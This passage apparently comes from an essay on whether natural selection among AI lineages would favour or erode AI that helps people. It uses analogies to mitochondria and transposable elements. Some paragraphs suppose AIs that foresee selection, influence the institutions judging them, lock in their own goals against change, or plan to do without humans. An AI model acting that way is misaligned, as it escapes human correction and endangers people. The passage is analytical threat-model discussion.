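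Lo and Zhao cite Rainey and Hochberg (2025) and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) for the idea that people and AI could go through a major evolutionary transition. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes a version that compares increasingly close ties between people and AI with the origins of chromosomes, complex cells like ours, and many-celled bodies. In each case, the question is whether cooperation, division of labour and shared interests could turn separate parties into one evolutionary individual. Shi adds that such an individual might still lack a single mind.

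*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that change only how information is stored and passed on, as writing did, from those that also create a new, larger unit on which selection acts. Only in the second kind would selection favour AI that keeps its human partners alive, as it favours mitochondria that keep their host cells alive.

Humans and AI do not yet reproduce together. One AI model serves millions of people, and a company can make another million copies of it without any user having a child. The company can also retire the model while all its users are still alive. Children don't inherit their parents' AI. Human and AI interests would coincide much more if each family had its own AI, which could be copied only when a child was born and was stopped when the family died out. But an AI that broke this rule could spread much faster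 than one that kept it, so this arrangement would have the problem that Hendrycks sees in every imposed dependence.

An older version of the idea doesn't depend on reproduction. In *Rise of the humanbot*, Solé (2017) suggested that a person and a robot who interacted for long enough might share so many memories that their separate identities blurred. *Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes that selection might act on pairs of people and AIs, in ways that people's values would explain less and less. It draws a comparison with transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in a genome. These multiplied when the genomes of complex cells became large enough to hold them, and some later acquired useful functions. Sequences derived from them make up nearly half of the human genome, and most have no known use. An AI that spread in this way might become a permanent part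 of human life without doing people much good.

Even mitochondria can be replaced. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism found in chinchilla guts, has lost its mitochondria completely. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that could do the one job they still needed mitochondria for. If people played the role of mitochondria in a merger with AI, robots might make them dispensable in the same way.

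### Companies, plans and slow selection

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, after rules on AI were lifted, the mix of AIs took between 600 and 2,200 generations to come close to what selection favoured. At about six months per generation, that is at least 300 years. Even Lee's median forecast puts self-sufficient AI only 50 years away, so over that period the choices of a few companies would matter far more than slow competition between lineages.

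Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AIs modify themselves, perhaps only minutes long. At one generation an hour, 600 would take 25 days. But shorter generations wouldn't simply speed up the model's results, because its failure rate and costs are per generation. If the number of failures per day didn't rise, most generations would pass without a failure, and selection would favour less help.

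Unlike evolution, companies can also notice a bad trait in a model and retrain the model to remove it, or go back to an older version. This gives them much more control than animal breeders have. But companies compete, and a firm that removed a profitable bad trait might lose its customers to one that didn't. The comparison with natural selection is less informative when there are fewer companies and they agree more on rules.

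AIs that plan could weaken the effect of selection further. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might foresee selection pressures, deliberately adapt to them, or influence the institutions that judge them. An AI that wanted to keep its present goals could check every copy for changes, leaving little variation for selection to act on. An AI that cared about people could grow as fast as its rivals and help people later, when doing so would take fewer resources, but people would have to survive until then.

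How strongly selection acts against helping people depends on how much growth a lineage gives up to do it. A lineage that gives up 10 per cent of its growth in every generation falls to half its rival's size within seven generations. One that gives up a billionth, the share that Redwood Research thinks would probably be enough to preserve Earth, takes about 700 million generations to fall that far. Once AI had vast resources, selection would therefore be a weak threat to the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for. The danger would be greater earlier, when sparing people might mean a month's delay in a close race.

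Butler's conjecture would be most likely to hold if there were only one AI. An AI lineage with rivals gains little by looking after people who also serve those rivals, just as a herder gains little by resting a pasture that everyone else's sheep can graze. A single AI that still needed people would get the whole benefit of keeping them healthy and could plan far enough ahead to see this, but it could also plan how to do without them.
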